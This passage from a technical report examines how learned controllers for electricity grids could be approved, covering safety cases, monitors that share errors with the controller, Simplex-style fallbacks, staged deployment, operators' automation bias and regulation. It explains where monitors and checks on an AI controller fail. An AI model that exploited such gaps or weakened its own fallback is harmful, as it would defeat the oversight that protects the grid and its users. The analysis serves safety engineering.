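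With no failures in 200 events, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of missing a request would be about 1.5% if the events were independent. The true bound is probably higher, because all the events were on one cluster in one week. They had little or no chance of revealing a fault that appears only in summer, after a software update or with a different mix of computing jobs.

The trial was also very small compared with the software's intended use. If each processor draws about 1.5 kW, the cluster uses roughly 0.15 MW, and a 40% cut frees 0.06 MW. National Grid suggests that such software could eventually free more than 2 GW across Britain, over 30,000 times as much. At that scale, reductions would change the grid's frequency and voltage, and those changes could trigger further responses. The cluster was too small for such feedback to appear, and the events it responded to were simulated.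 The trial could not show what would happen if many data centres resumed postponed work at once.

A cut within 30 seconds can help secondary control but may come too late to stop a fast fall in frequency. In the earlier example of a small grid, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in 4.8 seconds if nothing responded. The trial also tested planned reductions, whereas the 3.9 GW of data centres that left the American grid in July 2026 disconnected because their own protection reacted to a disturbance. A data centre could therefore follow all 200 requests and still disconnect at the next voltage dip.

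## Approving a learned controller: combining tests, safeguards and gradual deployment

No single kind of evidence described so far would justify letting a learned controller switch lines on a real grid. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries combine partial evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide one main claim into smaller, checkable claims and attach evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which tests each conclusion depends on. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, lists a University of York method for making safety cases for machine learning among the frameworks Ofgem is reviewing.

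### A safety case for a switching controller

A hypothetical controller proposes a switching action in one region every five minutes. A proposal is harmful if it would leave the region unable to survive the loss of some single component. A separate program checks every proposal and blocks those it predicts would be harmful. The main claim is that, in permitted operating states, the chance of carrying out a harmful action is at most 10⁻⁵ per decision, or about one harmful action a year.

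A controller that takes one harmful action a year would rarely cause an outage. If each action leaves the region dependent on a single line for an hour, and that line fails twice a year, the line will fail during that hour about once in 4,400 years. Outages would be more frequent if hot weather made both the controller and the line more likely to fail, or if nobody noticed for days that the region depended on one line.

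The permitted states must include only demand within the tested range and line outages that the tests covered. Measurements must also be complete and recent, and the region must hold enough reserve for the fallback described below. Designers should base the voltage limit on the actual protection settings of nearby plants, not on the grid's rules, which left too little margin in Spain.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Observation that would suspend approval |
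|---|---|---|
| The controller acts only in permitted states | Tests of the monitor with faulty and missing measurements | A decision made outside those states |
| At most 1 in 1,000 proposals is harmful | Simulation of randomly drawn operating states, then shadow operation | Twenty harmful proposals in a month, instead of about nine |
| The check misses at most 1 in 100 harmful proposals | Harmful proposals that testers plant on purpose | A miss caused by data that the controller also uses |
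| The grid model is accurate | Measured flows after each switching action | A flow more than 5% away from the prediction |
| The fallback can restore a safe state | Simulations from the edge of the permitted states, and drills | A failed drill |
| The tests still describe this controller and this grid | Records of software versions, settings and equipment | Retraining, or a change that the tests did not cover |

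The main claim needs a different rule because a single harmful action does not refute it. Even if the claim is true, the region has a 65% chance of at least one harmful action in a year. The chance of four or more is only about 2%, so engineers could withdraw approval at the fourth within a year. They should still act on a single event if its cause contradicts one of the smaller claims.

A safety case can fail if its writers only want to justify a system they already trust. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. A grid company could make the same mistake after a controller has run for a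 few years without incident. Ofgem recommends independent challenge, which a grid company could arrange by paying a separate team to look for ways the safety case's main claim might be false.

### When two layers fail together

The figure of 10⁻⁵ comes from multiplying two others. The controller proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions, and the check misses one harmful action in 100:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

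This is correct only if the check catches the controller's own mistakes as reliably as it catches harmful actions in general. If both programs use the same grid model, an error in that model can cause both to be wrong at once.

If a share c of harmful proposals comes from such a shared error, and the check misses all of these and 1% of the rest, then it misses a share c + 0.01 × (1 − c) of all harmful proposals.

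| Share of harmful proposals from a shared error | Share that the check misses | Harmful actions per decision | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 53 |
| All | 100% | 10⁻³ | 105 |

In the last row, the check provides no protection. Under the earlier assumptions about the line, an outage would result about once every 42 years. If every such outage grew into a large blackout, a region that used to have one large blackout every 20 years would have them about 50% more often.

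Dividing the claim can greatly reduce the amount of testing. By the zero-failure bound, testing the two programs together would take 300,000 decisions without a harmful action, or nearly three years. Testing them separately takes 3,000 decisions for the controller and 300 planted harmful proposals for the check. But if the testers use the check's own model to decide which proposals are harmful, they will never plant one that the model wrongly classifies as safe, so the check could block all 300 while c remained unknown.

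The testers could instead wait for the controller's own harmful proposals and identify them with a separate model and field measurements. They would expect about 30 harmful proposals in 30,000 decisions, or 104 days. If the check caught all 30, they could conclude that it misses at most about 10% of them. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 harmful proposals, or 300,000 decisions, as many as testing the two programs together. Using planted proposals reduces the number of decisions needed only if they resemble the real ones.

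Ofgem suggests monitoring AI with independent systems, such as a different AI component, a digital twin (a simulation updated with live measurements) or conventional protection. These systems help only to the extent that their errors differ from those of the AI they monitor. Measured power flows are a better safeguard against an incorrect model because they aren't calculated from it.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

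A runtime shield blocks or replaces single actions, while a fallback controller takes over altogether. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complicated controller runs the system as long as a monitor finds it in a safe region. If the system is about to leave that region, a simple, thoroughly tested controller replaces the complicated one. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older Boeing 747. With this design, engineers have to show that the monitor will detect trouble early enough for the simple controller to recover, rather than prove that the complicated controller is always right.

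The monitor can miss a departure if a sensor fails, if its data are several seconds old, or if the danger comes from something it doesn't measure. For example, a plant's incorrect protection setting doesn't affect the measurements until the plant disconnects.

Recovery depends on how early the monitor acts. Fulton and Platzer illustrate this with a car approaching an obstacle. The car may accelerate only if, after accelerating for a full reaction time, it could still brake before the obstacle. A grid needs a similar margin. Suppose a line can carry 350 MW indefinitely and up to 400 MW for ten minutes. The fallback lowers the flow by changing the output of power plants, which removes 5 MW a minute after a delay of two minutes. The highest flow from which it can recover is

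350 + 5 × (10 − 2) = 390 MW.

The monitor therefore has to hand over control while the flow that would follow any single equipment loss is still below 390 MW. If detection and handover take four minutes, the limit falls to 380 MW. If the learned controller has used most of the plants' spare capacity, leaving only 20 MW of relief, the limit is 370 MW. Because a learned controller can weaken its own fallback in this way without overloading anything, the monitor has to track spare capacity as well as flows.

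Stopping all switching isn't always a safe fallback, because the learned controller may have left the grid in an unusual arrangement that won't suit the next day's demand. Designers can limit the controller to arrangements for which engineers have tested a sequence of steps back to the normal one and confirmed that the grid meets the N-1 criterion after every step.

A fallback that takes minutes to work could not have stopped the Iberian collapse. To withstand such fast events, the grid needs enough margin before the disturbance and relays that respond correctly.

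Fulton and Platzer also use a monitor that compares the system's observed motion with the model's prediction. While the two agree, their learned controller may take only actions that are proved safe. When they disagree, no action is proved safe, so the algorithm lifts the restriction and rewards the controller for returning to conditions that the model predicts well. There is no safety guarantee until it does. Xie recommends giving control to a verified rule-based controller or to supervised operation when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. This is the better choice for a grid, but engineers may have verified the fallback controller on the same model that has just failed, so they should also test it on simulated grids with deliberately wrong line data and missing equipment.

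### From shadow operation to wider authority

A company can introduce a controller in stages, so that early mistakes do little damage. Each stage leaves something untested.

| Stage | What engineers learn | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | How the controller copes with live data, and how often it proposes harmful actions | How the grid responds to its actions |
| Advice to operators | How the grid responds to the proposals that operators accept | The proposals they reject, and operation without their approval |
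| Limited authority | How the controller handles the results of its own actions, in a few places and mild conditions | Severe conditions, and interaction with many other controllers |
| Wider authority | How it performs across more substations and seasons | Very rare failures, and later changes to the software or grid |

In shadow operation, the controller receives live data, and engineers record its decisions without carrying them out. This reveals problems that may not appear in stored data, such as late or contradictory measurements. Because consecutive decisions are so similar, engineers should count days rather than individual decisions. Ninety days without a bad decision are consistent with bad decisions on up to 3.3% of days, or about 12 days a year. A spring trial also provides very little evidence of how the controller would perform in January.

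In this stage, the controller never has to deal with the consequences of its choices. If it proposes opening a line at 14:00 and the operators leave the line closed, the data at 14:05 describe the grid with the line closed. With the line open, the controller's next decision might have been bad. Engineers can simulate the grid from its recorded state at 14:00, apply the proposal and let the controller continue, but any errors in the simulator then affect the result.

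Once operators begin to act on the controller's advice, engineers can compare the grid's real response with the prediction. But the operators' choices make the controller's record look better than it should. Suppose they accept 9,500 of 10,000 proposals and none does harm. The zero-failure bound on the rate of harm among accepted proposals is about 0.03%. The operators may have rejected the other 500 because they were harmful, so up to 5% of all proposals could be harmful. Before granting the controller any authority, engineers should simulate the rejected proposals and ask the operators why they rejected them.

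Giving the controller limited authority is the first real test of its decisions in sequence. The company might begin in mild weather, with an operator ready to intervene, at three substations where even the worst switching mistake could not overload a line. The hold points for new power plants in Australia serve a similar purpose. The battery test in Estonia showed that the limit should depend on the possible consequences, not just on the size of the equipment.

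As the controller's authority grows, problems can appear that no smaller trial could reveal, such as the decline that appeared in RAND's simulation once enough operators used AI. A retrained controller should go back to shadow operation unless engineers can show that it behaves differently from the old version only in situations they have tested separately.

### Operators who approve too readily

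Operators can get into the habit of approving a controller's advice, so requiring their approval may add less safety than it seems to. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who accepted every proposal would be right 99.9% of the time. A harmful proposal would reach the control room about once every three and a half days. If an earlier check removed 99% of the harmful proposals, one would arrive about once a year, and few operators would stay alert for it.

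Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had people perform a simulated flight task, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. People without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, had found similar errors among professional pilots.

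These experiments took place in flight simulators, so they don't show how often grid operators would make such mistakes. But conditions in control rooms are similar enough to take the risk seriously. The workload there is also rising, and an operator with less time for each decision has more reason to accept a plausible suggestion. According to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the number of balancing instructions from Britain's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000.

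Ofgem warns against trusting AI too much or too little, and adds that staff may lose skills when AI takes over their work. This loss of skill would also weaken a fallback that returns control to the operators. They would have to take over in conditions that the controller could not handle, after months with little practice.

Operators who approve a controller's recommendations without checking them can still make fewer harmful decisions than operators working alone. If operators alone chose a harmful action once in 200 decisions, and the controller once in 1,000, unchecked approval would cut harmful actions by four-fifths. But the safety case should not count unchecked approval as an additional safeguard. A company can measure how much protection the operators' approval adds by planting wrong recommendations in a training simulator. If operators catch half of them, their approval halves the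 rate of harmful actions from mistakes of that kind. They may catch fewer of the mistakes that come from a wrong grid model, because their screens usually show the same model's predictions.

### What regulators and industry bodies ask for

Ofgem's guidance says that AI systems "cannot be fully tested", so it expects the wider system around an AI component to provide much of the overall reliability, which is why fallbacks and monitors are needed. Butler and Finelli found that testing could not establish very low failure rates for conventional software either, so the guidance overstates the contrast when it says such software "may be fully tested".

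The guidance describes good practice and adds no legal duties. In June 2026 Ofgem began asking companies how they show that their AI works as intended. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) reports that early discussions revealed no shared understanding of how much evidence is enough. It asks what level of rigour suits safety-critical uses, but proposes no new requirements. The UK government has also found that many regulatory frameworks suit fixed, predictable systems better than adaptive ones. It warns that without assurance methods designed for the sector, companies may be too cautious about AI or use it without adequate safeguards.

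In August 2026, EPRI announced a more detailed scheme, *SAFERai.power*, which will provide a template for a file on each important use of AI. The file covers the system's purpose, the origin of its data, its limitations, test results, monitoring, incidents and the changes that require a new assessment. EPRI distinguishes advice, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use, and expects stronger safeguards as a system gains authority.

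EPRI also asks for separate evidence from the supplier and from the company using the product, because a sound product can be unsafe with the wrong permissions or connections. This would help with the gap between type tests and real installations described earlier. The scheme is still at an early stage. EPRI plans to publish templates for safety and reliability cases between months 13 and 18 of its two-year programme, and to release the full set of software tools in 2028. T&D World lists more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM and several large utilities. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook* (2026) gives American utilities a shorter review to use in the meantime, with stricter checks for uses with more serious consequences.

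NERC has also published white papers on AI in real-time operations. These are advisory, whereas its reliability standards are mandatory.

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. Such systems will need risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions. A program that blocks dangerous switching actions would seem to be a safety component, but a controller that switches lines only to reduce costs might not be, although its mistakes could be just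 as harmful.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new date for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the law making this change took effect on 27 July 2026.

Ofgem's guidance, EPRI's published plan and the AI Act all lack a numerical reliability target for a learned grid controller. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and NERC's white papers could not impose a binding target. There is a reasonable case for leaving the figure open, because a single number would be too strict for a forecasting tool and perhaps too lenient for a controller that can disconnect a city. But without a target, a company that accepts one harmful action a year and another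 that accepts 105 could both submit complete documentation. A specific figure, as at Sizewell B, would at least let regulators distinguish between the two companies.
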